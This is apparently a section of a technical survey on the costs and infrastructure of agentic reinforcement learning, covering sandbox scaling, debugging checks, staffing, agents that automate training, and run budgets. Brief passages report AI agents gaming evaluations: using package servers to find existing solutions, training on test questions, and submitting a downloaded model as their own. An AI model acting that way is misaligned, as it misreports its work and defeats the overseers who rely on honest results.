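Sandboxes can cost more than GPUs in long runs that use few GPUs. Liu and colleagues calculated the cost of keeping 252 large sandboxes open for the 70 hours of one of their runs. Their estimates range from $1,709 on rented servers to $14,718 with Runloop; E2B and Daytona would each cost $8,121. The run used eight B200 GPUs, which would cost about $4,200 at Modal's listed price.

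The sandboxes cost the team almost nothing extra because they ran on the GPU server's spare processors. In a ten-minute test, more than 200 sandboxes together used at most about 50 of the server's 176 available vCPUs. A group that rents a whole GPU server should try this first, but it has to monitor memory, because an agent's program that suddenly uses too much could also crash the training.

Another cheap option is spot servers, which the cloud company can take back at short notice. At the rates in *Orchard* (2026), running 128 sandboxes with 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB each for 240 hours would cost about $830 on spot servers and $7,100 to $10,300 on hosted services. Losing a server would interrupt the eight rollouts on it, which is tolerable if the framework can rerun them.

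### Starting hundreds at once

Sandboxes that work well in a small test can fail when a training step requests hundreds at once. When Chen and colleagues ran 960 concurrent rollouts with verl and Modal, some sandboxes never started and others took an hour. They cut the number to 96, but this made the generator inefficient. Later stages of the run used 256 and 360 concurrent rollouts.

The team suspected their own code and couldn't find the cause during training. Afterwards, they worked with Modal and traced the problem to a resource limit on their account. Large numbers of sandboxes ran reliably once Modal raised the limit. Modal had given the team free credits and technical help, which another customer might not get.

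A group should therefore check its limits and start the full number of sandboxes once before renting GPUs. Modal lists 250 containers on its free plan and 10,000 on its $250-a-month plan. E2B's *Billing & limits* lists 20 sandboxes at once on the free plan and 100 on the $150 plan, with 500 more for another $500 a month. On the $150 plan, a group can start five sandboxes a second, so a batch of 64 would take about 13 seconds and a batch of 512 about 100 seconds.

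Limits on how quickly sandboxes can be stopped can also cause problems. Amazon's team first used a hosted service from Amazon's cloud business, with a default limit of 30 stop requests a second. Even after the team obtained higher limits, many rollouts finishing at once generated about 117 stop requests a second, including retries, and other rollouts timed out.

Running Kubernetes avoids a hosting company's limits but has its own bottlenecks. Yan and colleagues requested 10,000 sandboxes at once through an open-source manager called agent-sandbox. With its default settings, only 1,124 became usable, and 2,570 were still running after the program that requested them had ended. All 10,000 worked once the team spaced out the requests and retried the ones that failed. Amazon's own system delivered half of them in 116 seconds and the rest within 308 seconds.

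A server with spare processors can still fail to start a sandbox, because each sandbox also needs a network address. When Kubernetes placed 1,000 sandboxes in its usual way, up to 65 landed on one server and 254 failed to get an address on the first try. None failed when the team placed at most three on each server. A small group running 64 sandboxes is unlikely to have this problem, but abandoned sandboxes can use up its quota or add to its bill at any scale.

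Some sandbox failures will remain, so they are worth counting separately from wrong answers. Sandbox errors ended about 0.1% of rollouts in two of Liu and colleagues' runs and 7.7% in a third.

### Images and outside services

SWE-Gym has a separate image for each of its 2,400 tasks, and together they take up about 6 terabytes, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox*. Downloading them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than 13 hours. Yan and colleagues found that a sandbox typically started in 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image and in 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy.

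In Huang and colleagues' samples, sandboxes used only 4% to 13% of the data in their images. DeepSeek therefore loads each part of an image when a program needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with over an hour when the servers downloaded complete images first. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes doing the same with Nydus, a free program.

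Sandboxes may also depend on websites or package servers that the group doesn't control. If one of these is slow, the tests can time out, and a correct patch gets no reward. Yan and colleagues graded the reference fixes for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different conditions. Blocking internet access changed the result for 11 tasks.

*LEGO-RL* avoids this problem by putting everything the tests need into the image. The group can then block network access, which also guards against cheating. DeepSeek's agents, for example, used package servers to look for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write.

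### What DeepSeek built

DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform, shows what a large laboratory needs. One installation has about 160 servers with 30,000 processor cores in total. It runs about 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at once, or nearly 13 per core.

DSec offers four kinds of sandbox through one programming interface. Short programs run in containers that are already running, while most software tasks get their own container. Small virtual machines provide stronger isolation, and full virtual machines run Android or graphical programs.

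It also builds environments from separate layers for the operating system, the task's code and the agent's tools, so updating a tool doesn't require rebuilding every image that contains it. A test workload finished in 45 minutes when sandboxes attached these layers, compared with 79 minutes when each sandbox had to unpack an archive of the same files.

DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work. DSec can pause the sandboxes, free most of their memory and resume the rollouts later. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the harness has also run on DSec, so interrupting a GPU job no longer loses the agent's progress.

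An outside group training on one or two GPU servers doesn't need most of this. DeepSeek's largest jobs request up to 32,000 sandboxes, while the slime example uses 64 rollouts at a time. The group can still copy some of the ideas, such as loading images on demand and blocking network access separately for each task. DeepSeek has released part of its storage software, but the full system also relies on a large shared file store.

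### Running without containers

*SWE-MiniSandbox* runs agents without containers. Each agent gets a private directory, and standard Linux features stop it from seeing files elsewhere. The system unpacks the repository and a small Python environment, typically about 100 MB, instead of a full container image.

This cut storage from 295 GB to 13.5 GB for SWE-smith, and from 605 GB to 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, where each task needs its own environment. It also cut the time to prepare a sandbox during training from 89 seconds to about 24. If the GPUs would otherwise wait, saving 65 seconds at each of 100 steps shortens training by 1.8 hours, or about 14 GPU-hours on an eight-GPU server.

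The models learned about equally well with and without containers. After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified without containers and 8.6% with them. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.8% without containers and 12.4% with them.

The speed advantage disappeared when the team ran 256 sandboxes on one server. Preparation then took 116 seconds, nearly as long as with containers, and the average rollout took 551 seconds instead of 431. Spreading the 256 sandboxes over two servers cut preparation to 21 seconds and the average rollout to 259 seconds, so the single server had been overloaded.

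The method works only on Linux and isolates agents less strongly than containers do. It also suits projects that install easily, and the team used only the roughly 20,000 SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default installation commands. It could be most useful on a shared university cluster, where users often don't have permission to run containers.

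## Getting a run to work: debugging, staff and skills

A group can have enough GPUs, sandboxes and tasks and still teach its model nothing, because a fault in any of the connections between them can spoil the reward or the update. Mercor and the developers of SkyRL therefore checked their system in a fixed order before training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B:

1. Run the untrained model on all the training tasks and remove the errors that the environment causes.
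2. Read the rollouts and repair the harness.
3. Make sure the trainer receives exactly the tokens that the generator wrote.
4. Tune the GPU settings, then compare the probabilities that the trainer and the generator give to the same tokens.
5. Train on 32 tasks and see whether the reward rises.
6. Compare training settings on a 35B model.

Only the last of these steps used much computing power.

### Environment errors and harness repairs

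Mercor recommends running the first check with as many simultaneous rollouts as the training run will have, because some faults appear only under load. With more than 800 rollouts in progress, requests to the judging model exceeded its provider's rate limit. Running hundreds of agents in one Python process kept breaking their connections to the tools, so the team gave each agent its own process. The team also set a time limit on every download, tool call and shutdown, and decided for each remaining type of error whether to retry the step or end the rollout.

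Even a small error rate in the rewards can cause wrong updates in GRPO. Suppose a model always solves a certain task, but 5% of its rollouts get a reward of 0 because the sandbox failed. About 34% of groups of eight then contain at least one false failure. If there is exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. The trainer then makes the actions in a correct rollout less likely, on a task that should have produced no update. At an error rate of 1%, about 8% of groups contain at least one false failure.

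Harness faults are harder to count, because the rollout finishes normally and the model looks weak. Mercor found that its PowerPoint tool returned an empty result even when the call had worked, and that its PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Some Python packages were missing, so agents wasted turns finding out what was installed. Repairing these faults, shortening long tool results and letting the model retry malformed calls raised the untrained 35B model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%. Mercor estimates that training for one full pass over the tasks with the old harness would have raised the reward by about as much.

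Tim Dettmers, who led the SERA project at Ai2, had a similar experience in 2024 with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench. The model often misspelled function names when it called tools. Matching each name to the closest real one raised its score to 7%, and adding missing closing tags raised it to 14%. Further repairs brought it to 24%, all without training the model.

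A group that skips this step may pay for reinforcement learning that mostly teaches the model to work around a broken tool. It may also mistake a gain from repairing the harness for a gain from training, unless it retests the starting model after the repairs.

### A token fault that doesn't crash

If a harness saves only text, the trainer can get different tokens from those the model wrote, as in the earlier "unhappy" example. Mercor gives the example of a search command, `<search>`. The model writes it as three tokens, `<`, `search` and `>`, but the trainer may get two, `<search` and `>`, because the vocabulary also has a single token for `<search`.

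Suppose the model gave the opening bracket a probability of 60% and the combined token 2%. If the rollout succeeded, the trainer raises the probability of the combined token instead of the bracket that the model chose. The run doesn't crash, because both versions consist of valid tokens that spell the same text, and the trainer can calculate an update from either. Most other tokens are still correct, so the reward may even rise, but more slowly than it should.

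In a long rollout, the fault can also change what the model reads, because each new request contains the model's earlier output. If the server splits that text differently, the model continues from tokens that don't match the ones it generated. Having the server return its token numbers corrects the record of each reply but doesn't prevent this mismatch, so the trainer has to treat one rollout as several separate pieces. Mercor rewrote its harness to send and receive token numbers throughout, which takes more work but keeps the rollout in one piece.

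Comparing the trainer's and the generator's log probabilities catches many faults of this kind but can miss those that affect few tokens. If one token in 1,000 is wrong and its log probability differs by 3, the average difference rises by only 0.003, a tenth of the level that Mercor considers healthy. It is safer to also check that the token numbers are identical.

The generator's software can also be at fault. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. Its automated diagnosis cost about $30 per case and found the causes of 17 known errors and 4 new ones. A group that can't explain a mismatch should therefore test another version of the generator's software before rewriting its own code.

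### Training on 32 tasks, then on a smaller model

For the fifth check, Mercor chose 32 tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and trained on all of them at every step, with eight rollouts per task. A model should soon improve on tasks it practises repeatedly. If it doesn't, a longer run on more tasks is unlikely to work.

This test exposed a bad grader. Tasks that Mercor graded by comparing files before and after the rollout were much harder to learn than tasks graded on the agent's final reply. The program that extracted the changes was inaccurate, and the tasks became learnable once the team replaced it. The test can't prove that a grader is sound, though, since the reward would also rise if the model learned to cheat.

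Each update in this test takes 256 rollouts, so 20 updates would take 5,120. At SkyRL-Agent's rate of 4.3 H100-minutes per rollout, that would cost about $1,080. A smaller group could cut the cost to about $270 by using eight tasks.

Mercor then compared training settings on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It scored each version three times on APEX-Agents, its own benchmark of 480 office tasks, because the score from a single pass could vary by one to three points. The best setting was the equal weighting of tasks described earlier, which had a reported gain of 3.9 points.

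A small group would find this step hard to afford. One pass over Mercor's 1,928 training tasks with 16 rollouts each takes about 30,800 rollouts, nearly five times as many as the whole slime example used, and each setting needed its own pass. Testing one version three times takes another 1,440 rollouts. A small group would do better to copy settings from a published run and spend its money on the earlier checks.

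The final run raised the 397B model's pass@1 on APEX-Agents from 16.11% to 27.29%. Most of the gain remained when Mercor tested the model with a very different harness, and its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning didn't fall. Mercor, which sells the training tasks, concludes that data mattered more than algorithms, because training as a whole added 10 to 12 points, while the best setting added only 3.9. But the gain from training as a whole includes the effects of the algorithm and the repaired environment as well as the tasks.

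### Six attempts to reproduce open recipes

A group that starts from somebody else's recipe doesn't avoid this work. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a log that one team published in June 2026, describes six attempts:

| Recipe | Model | GPUs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals (terminal tasks) | Qwen2.5-7B | 4 H100s | Success on held-out tasks rose from about 15.5% to 51% |
| Echo (terminal tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 8 H100s | Plain GRPO rose from 25.4% to 30.8%; Echo's own method crashed at step 23 |
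| slime's coding example | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64 H100s in the official script | Never trained |
| Polar (repository tasks) | Qwen3.5-4B | 8 H100s | Reward went up and down; abandoned |
| tau-bench (customer service) | Qwen3-4B | 4 H100s | Rose from 73.9% to 79.1%, then paused as too slow |
| Search-R1 (questions answered by searching) | Qwen2.5-3B | 4 H100s | Reward rose steadily |

The two clearest successes, Endless Terminals and Search-R1, had the simplest requirements. The team could build containers for all but 138 of the Endless Terminals tasks, but the run still took about three days, at eight to nine minutes per step. Search-R1 needs no sandboxes, because its only tool searches a text collection on the same machine.

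Missing tasks held back three of the others. The Echo paper used 8,770 tasks, but 6,170 of them are unpublished. The slime example describes the task format but includes no tasks, and it relies on the hosted sandbox service E2B, which the team didn't have. The Polar paper used 4,500 tasks, but the team had only 293.

The remaining problems were mostly in the infrastructure. Echo's method failed when the generator returned a server error after resuming its turn on the GPUs. In the Polar run, the system didn't detect stuck agents, weight updates could hang, and GPU memory filled up after about 60 steps. In tau-bench, a model behind an outside API played the customer, and the GPUs running the agent were almost idle while waiting for the customer model's replies.

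Search-R1 had a silent fault like the ones described above. The generator didn't stop at the end of a search command, so the model kept writing and then learned from the extra text. The fault also put the token records out of step with the model's turns, without causing an obvious crash. Adding two stop markers to the settings fixed the fault.

The log's conclusion is that the reinforcement learning itself works and that infrastructure is the hard part, but the evidence that the learning works is mixed. In the Echo attempt, the 5.4-point gain from plain GRPO was measured with four tries at each of 60 tasks, so it is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The Polar run used a model an eighth the size of the paper's, a tenth of the paper's learning rate, and only four tasks per update. Any of these changes could have stopped it from learning, even with perfect infrastructure.

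The log shows the kinds of problem that a capable team can meet with 4 to 8 GPUs. It covers one team, a few recipes and mostly a single attempt at each, which is too little to estimate a failure rate for outside groups in general. It also doesn't record the team's hours. Money or newer public releases could remove some of the obstacles. By the previous section's estimates, hosted sandboxes for slime's 6,400 rollouts would cost about $300 to $1,400, and a group could replace the missing tasks with OpenSWE's.

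### Who is needed, and for how long

These accounts point to five skills:

- Infrastructure engineering, to keep hundreds of containers, tools and outside services working at once.
- Distributed training and model serving, to fit the model on the GPUs and find faults in memory, numerical precision and weight transfer.
- Reinforcement learning, to choose settings and to tell a slow start from a failure.
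- Evaluation, to read rollouts, test graders and decide whether a gain is larger than the noise.
- Knowledge of the job that the agent will do, so that somebody notices when a legal memo with a high score is bad.

One person can cover several of these. A team that uses a tested recipe for a small model needs less of the second and third because the recipe's developers have already made most of those choices. It still needs the first and fourth because its containers, tasks and accounts will differ from theirs.

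Published projects vary widely in size. In 2025, a single developer built *Terminal-Bench-RL* to train terminal agents on up to 32 H100s, but couldn't afford a full training run. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks for *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). Their company, Surge AI, sells training data, and the author list doesn't show how many experts built the tasks.

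| Project | People named | Time reported | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal-Bench-RL* | 1 | None | Software and tasks, no full run |
| Mehta and colleagues | 3 | None | Authors |
| SERA, according to Dettmers | 5 | About 17 months | Researchers, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning |
| Mercor | 7 "and others" | None | Contributors to the 35B and 397B runs |
| Raoof and colleagues | 50 | None | Authors, with over 100 experiments on training data |

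SERA's history shows why these numbers are hard to turn into working time. Dettmers began working on coding agents in August 2024 and stopped for health reasons the following February. For long periods the team was mainly one intern, Ethan Shen, who had never worked on coding agents. Two others joined later, one with reinforcement learning experience and one to prepare the release. The team also spent part of the 17 months on two earlier methods that it abandoned, so repeating the final method would take far less time.

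Mercor's team also had earlier experience and outside help. The company had reported two earlier training runs on similar tasks in January and February 2026, SkyRL's developers worked on the project, and Anyscale helped set up the cluster. Some people worked on more than one of these projects. Charlie Ruan worked on Mercor's runs and OpenThoughts-Agent, and Shen worked on SERA and OpenThoughts-Agent. A new group wouldn't have that experience and would probably need longer than an experienced team of the same size.

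Since nobody has published the hours, any staffing estimate is partly a guess. The following one assumes competent engineers who are new to this kind of training:

| Job | People | Months | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of up to 9B, public tasks, tested recipe | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Model of about 30B, some new tasks and a changed harness | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 6 to 12 |
| Model of several hundred billion parameters, mostly new tasks | 5 to 8 | 4 to 6 | 20 to 48 |

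The table leaves out the experts who write tasks. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for work on graders, a person-month of 160 hours costs $16,000. That is more than the estimated $6,230 to $9,440 GPU bill for the slime example, so even a small project may spend more on its engineer than on its GPUs.

### What coding agents can do

Coding agents already do some of this work. Mercor had them search rollouts for patterns, such as a tool that fails unusually often, and used Claude Code in one overnight session to find faster settings for its trainer. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes agents that install the software, fix build errors, and launch and monitor experiments. NVIDIA, though, benefits if easier training leads people to buy more GPUs.

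The most relevant test so far required agents to build the whole training loop. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300s to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 655 terminal tasks. The agents started from a minimal framework and had no internet access. For comparison, the team ran a published recipe for the same model in the Miles framework, on the same hardware for the same time. The score is the average success rate on 73 held-out terminal tasks and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

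| Who built the training | Score | API cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained model) | 38.4% | – |
| Published Miles recipe | 53.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.3% | $62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.0% | $11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.7% | $85 |
| Open-weight agents (seven of eight) | 39.2–44.2% | $1–22 |
| MiniMax M3 with Codex | 18.2% | $12 |

The differences between the three best agents and the Miles recipe are within the noise. The agents could use the 73 terminal tasks to choose their final checkpoint, which may have raised that half of their scores. But they never saw the SWE-bench tasks, of which the model trained by Opus 5.5 solved 45%, compared with 42% for Miles and 33% for the untrained model. So for about $11 to $85 plus GPU time, an agent can do engineering that would take many people weeks.

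The weaker agents' runs mostly failed silently. One exported its model without some of the trained weights. Two reloaded saved settings in a way that kept the learning rate at an early value. MiniMax M3 with Codex trained on records that left out what the tools had returned, and its model was far worse than the untrained one.

One of the two agents with the stuck learning rate, Kimi K3 with Claude Code, also lost nearly all of its updates to rounding. It restarted each round from weights saved in BF16, a compact number format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, BF16 can only store values about 0.0001 apart, so adding an update of 0.000001 leaves the weight unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 avoided this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, and Opus 5 avoided it by raising the learning rate.

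Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues supplied the tasks, the graders, working sandboxes and a model that already solved over a third of the test tasks. These were missing or broken in many of the attempts in the reproduction log, so the result doesn't show that an agent could have made those attempts work. Each agent ran only once, for half a day on four GPUs, and no comparable test covers a run of several weeks on hundreds of GPUs. The test was harder than real work in one respect, because an outside group's agent could install SkyRL or slime.

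Earlier in the year, agents were less successful at choosing reinforcement learning and getting gains from it. In April, *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent raised a model's score on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, from 6% to 93% with a little SFT followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. But on the benchmark's five other tasks, reinforcement learning was never the best final method within the fixed budget.

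Another benchmark gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to improve a small model by any permitted method. In March, *PostTrainBench* (2026) reported that the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions. By November, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%, and a system that made the open-weight GLM-5.2 plan its experiments from published research reached 39.0%. The benchmark's rules changed between the two reports, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Most of this work is fine-tuning on single answers, which is easier to run than training with sandboxes.

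Agents also make many training attempts that don't help. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21% of GPT-5.5's 522 attempts on PostTrainBench improved the result, compared with 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 202. A low success rate matters little when an attempt takes minutes. But at GPT-5.5's rate, one improvement takes about five attempts, which would cost at least $31,000 if each were a full run of the slime example. A group should therefore let agents experiment on small models and a few tasks, and have a person approve the expensive runs.

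Written guidance makes agents more reliable. When Gao and colleagues collected 100 rollouts of frontier models training other models, the agent used too little data in 22, produced a model that didn't stop writing properly in 23 and delivered no final model in 4. With instructions that warned about these mistakes, the numbers fell to 3, 14 and 0. A list of checks like Mercor's could help an agent in the same way.

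Training an agent specifically for this work may also help. In *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, the developer Danau5tin describes training a 35B model to write reinforcement learning jobs for models of up to 1.7B parameters. After more than a thousand such jobs, its average reward on an unfamiliar type of task had risen from 0.40 to 0.55, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only ten trials before training and ten after.

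Somebody still has to check how an agent got its result. Agents in *PostTrainBench* sometimes trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own. The most useful division of labour for an outside group is probably to have a strong agent write and monitor the training code while a person checks the graders, reads rollouts and keeps the final test tasks where the agent can't access them. This could reduce a small project's staffing to the low end of the estimate or below, but nobody has yet measured how many hours it saves.

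## What published runs cost, and three worked budgets

A few teams have published enough about their hardware to price a complete training run. The prices below use the median on-demand rates for November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*: $1.94 an hour for an Nvidia A100, $3.92 for an H100 and $4.61 for an H200. Earlier estimates used $2.95 for an H100, so the same H100 hours cost a third more here. A group that shops around may pay less, since EconoTimes put actual H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October.

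### Published runs at the same prices

In *DeepSWE* (July 2025), the GPU rental company Together AI and a research team called Agentica trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 repository tasks from R2E-Gym. Each of the 200 updates used 64 tasks, with eight rollouts per task. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of the tests within five minutes.

The update excluded rollouts that reached the limit on time, actions or tokens. An agent sometimes wrote a correct patch, failed to identify it as correct, and then edited unrelated files. Rewarding such rollouts would have reinforced the aimless editing. In a comparison on a 14B model, excluding rollouts that reached a limit prevented or delayed reward collapse.

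| Run | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | Cost | Training tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals recipe, rerun with Qwen2.5-7B | 4 H100s, about 3 days | 288 | $1,130 | Under 2,400 | Held-out tasks from the same set: 15.5% to 51% |
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, 8B coding model | 4 H200s, 72 hours | 288 | $1,330 | 8,000 | SWE-bench Verified: 26.6% to 28.0% |
| Raoof and colleagues, Qwen3-8B after light SFT | 24 A100s, 46 hours | 1,104 | $2,140 | 5,000 | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks): 23.7% to 35.7% |
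| Ivison and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 64 H100s (assumed), 1 to 2 days | 1,536 to 3,072 | $6,000 to $12,000 | 13,565 | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 20.5% to 29.6% |
| Cao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 H100s, about 12 days | 4,601 | $18,000 | 4,500 | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4% to 39.4% |
| Together AI, Qwen3-32B | 64 H100s, 6 days | 9,216 | $36,100 | 4,500 | SWE-bench Verified: 23% to 42.2% |

Ivison and colleagues used eight machines, two for training and six for generation, but don't say how many GPUs each had. The table assumes eight per machine, the usual number. The A100 price may be slightly low for Raoof and colleagues' run, because they used cards with 80 GB of memory and Sarı's median also includes cheaper 40 GB cards.

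A run's cost is a poor guide to how much the model improves. The model trained with plain GRPO for $1,330 solved only seven more of the benchmark's 500 tasks than the starting model, a difference that could be chance. The paper's own method, which also trains the model to pick out the context that supports an answer, reached 30.2% for about the same price. Raoof and colleagues' run cost 60% more than the GRPO run and gained 12 points, though on a smaller test.

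### The runs that don't appear in the table

A published price usually covers only the run that worked, but Together AI also lists several failed attempts. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B in four ways on rollouts from Claude models, then tried reinforcement learning on each resulting model. None had improved after 100 updates. If each update took as much GPU time as one in the final run, the four failed runs used twice the final run's GPU time, or about $72,000 at current prices. Training on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym also gave little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed.

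The costs of comparing methods add up in the same way. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* reports ten agentic training runs of about the same length, which cost around $13,300 in total, or $1,330 each. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9B model on thirteen task sets, which would cost $78,000 to $157,000 if each run took one to two days.

Ivison and colleagues write that training often collapsed after 300 updates. Using larger groups of rollouts and calculating the model's final layer at higher precision both helped. More reliable sandboxes sometimes let training continue smoothly to 1,000 updates instead of collapsing at 300.

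An outside group can avoid most of the comparisons by copying a finished recipe, but should still expect to train more than once. In the first two budgets below, the low case assumes one failed run as long as the final one, and the high case assumes three. All three budgets use the previous section's staffing estimates, at $16,000 per person-month.

### A 7B to 9B model on public terminal tasks

The recipe by Ivison and colleagues suits this budget because they released the tasks, code and trained models. They trained for 500 updates with 256 rollouts per update, but a group may be able to stop earlier. In June, Ai2's *TMax 9B* described an earlier version of the model, whose best checkpoint came after 200 updates.

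| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $2,400 | $12,000 | 200 updates at the faster published pace, or 500 at the slower. Assumed: 64 H100s |
| Trial and failed runs | $2,400 | $36,100 | Assumed: one or three more runs |
| Sandboxes | $2,500 | $12,600 | $3,150 per 500 updates |
| Testing | $800 | $3,400 | Assumed: 5 or 21 tests, at 15 minutes per rollout |
| Judging | $0 | $0 | The tasks' own tests give the reward |
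| Tasks | $0 | $0 | Free to download |
| Staff | $16,000 | $32,000 | Assumed: 1 or 2 person-months |
| **Total** | **$24,100** | **$96,100** | |

The sandbox price is Ivison and colleagues' estimate of what one run would cost on Daytona. They ran their own sandboxes because they found hosted ones too expensive during development. The testing line follows their method of running each benchmark task three times, four at a time on one H200. That takes about 35 hours for the 189 tasks in Terminal-Bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

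Staff time makes up two-thirds of the low case, while failed runs are the largest item in the high case. A student or hobbyist who doesn't count their own time would pay about $8,100 in the low case, or less with a smaller run like the one on Endless Terminals. But the cheapest published runs in the table began with tasks and software that already worked, so a beginner shouldn't plan on spending only $1,130.

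### A 32B to 35B model on public software tasks

The budget for this size uses GPU-hours from the two Qwen3-32B runs, both of which finished training and produced a measured gain. The low case copies Cao and colleagues' run of 64,000 rollouts, and the high case copies DeepSWE's run of 102,400.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $18,000 | $36,100 | 4,601 or 9,216 H100-hours |
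| Trial and failed runs | $18,000 | $108,400 | Assumed: one or three more runs |
| Sandboxes | $6,100 | $43,000 | E2B's prices. Assumed: 520 or 1,140 seconds per rollout |
| Testing | $1,000 | $7,300 | Assumed: 3,000 or 16,000 rollouts at the price of training rollouts |
| Judging | $0 | $0 | Repository tests give the reward |
| Tasks | $1,900 | $1,900 | Storing and moving 4,500 images. Assumed: OpenSWE's 42 cents each |
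| Staff | $96,000 | $192,000 | Assumed: 6 or 12 person-months |
| **Total** | **$141,000** | **$388,700** | |

The high case for testing is large because the score from one pass over a benchmark isn't very precise. Together AI averaged DeepSWE's score over 16 passes of SWE-bench Verified, which took 8,000 rollouts. Testing the starting model the same way brings the total to 16,000.

The sandbox estimate is roughly in line with the hardware DeepSWE used. DeepSWE ran 512 containers at once, and these, together with containers from parallel experiments, crashed Docker, so the team moved them to a Kubernetes cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. At about 10 cents per core-hour, close to the rented-server price given earlier, 1,000 cores would cost $14,400 for six days, compared with the $10,700 per run allowed in the high case.

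Staff is again the largest item, at 68% of the low case and 49% of the high case, which limits the savings from cheaper GPUs. At EconoTimes' GPU price of $2.74 an hour, the training bill would fall by 30%, but the whole budget by only 8% to 11%. Cutting two person-months of work would save about as much as that discount in the high case and about three times as much in the low case.

A group could also use a hosted service such as Tinker, where 64,000 rollouts of 50 turns with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would cost about $13,100, compared with $18,000 for Cao and colleagues' run on rented GPUs. Tinker might also save staff time, but it would train only an adapter.

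### How this compares with pretraining

The software budget may sound large, but it pays for a tiny amount of computing compared with what went into the original model. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, pretraining the 32B model took about

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion = 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the tokens, which takes about two more operations per parameter. If all 64,000 rollouts in Cao and colleagues' run had filled their context of about 32,000 tokens, the run would have taken

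8 × 32 billion × 64,000 × 32,000 = 5.2 × 10²⁰ operations,

or 0.008% of pretraining. The result leaves out the extra work of handling long contexts, but a different calculation gives an upper limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If every GPU in the high case ran at that speed for all four training runs, which is impossible in practice, the total would be 1.3 × 10²³, or about 2% of pretraining.

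Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a group that modifies a model counts as a provider, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen3-32B, a third is 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A group training the way Cao and colleagues did would need about 280 million rollouts to reach that threshold, which would cost $79 million in GPU time alone.

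The upper limit is a larger share of pretraining compute for a model that uses few parameters per token. If Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also saw 36 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, and the high case would come to 20% of that if the GPUs ran at full speed. The real share would still be far below 1%, because the GPUs spend most of their time on work other than calculation.

An outside group can raise a model's SWE-bench Verified score by 15 points while staying thousands of times below the guideline's threshold. A company that continues pretraining on a large scale may exceed the threshold, but nearly all agentic training by outside groups will fall below it.

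### A 400B model on commissioned office tasks

Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 office tasks, using 12 machines for generation and 8 for training. Its account doesn't give the type of GPU, the number of GPUs per machine or the length of the run, so any figure for the compute cost is an estimate.

The budget assumes eight H200s per machine, or 160 in total. The 64 in the training machines would have about 9 terabytes of memory. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, full training takes 6.4 terabytes, not counting the rollouts. 64 H100s would have only 5.1 terabytes, so Mercor would have had to keep part of the training data in ordinary memory.

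Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports training GLM-5, a larger model, on software tasks with 28 H200 machines. Each update used 256 rollouts and took less than five minutes. With eight GPUs per machine, that is at most 4.4 GPU-minutes per rollout. Prime Intellect sells computing and was advertising the speed of its framework, so this figure suits the low case.

The high case uses Mercor's settings. With 300 rollouts in progress on 160 GPUs, a 40-minute rollout takes 21 GPU-minutes. The 40 minutes is an assumption, but Mercor's rollouts could be very long, since it allowed up to 160,000 tokens of context during training.

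The low case has one pass over 2,000 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, and the high case has three passes. The high case's trial runs are one failed run of the same size and eight comparisons of settings on the 35B model, at about $8,600 per comparison.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $400,000 | $4,000,000 | 2,000 tasks at $200 or $2,000 each |
| Copied applications | $0 | $300,000 | Mercor's free tools, or one faithful copy of a complex product |
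| Final run | $10,800 | $157,400 | Assumed: 32,000 rollouts at 4.4 GPU-minutes, or 96,000 at 21 |
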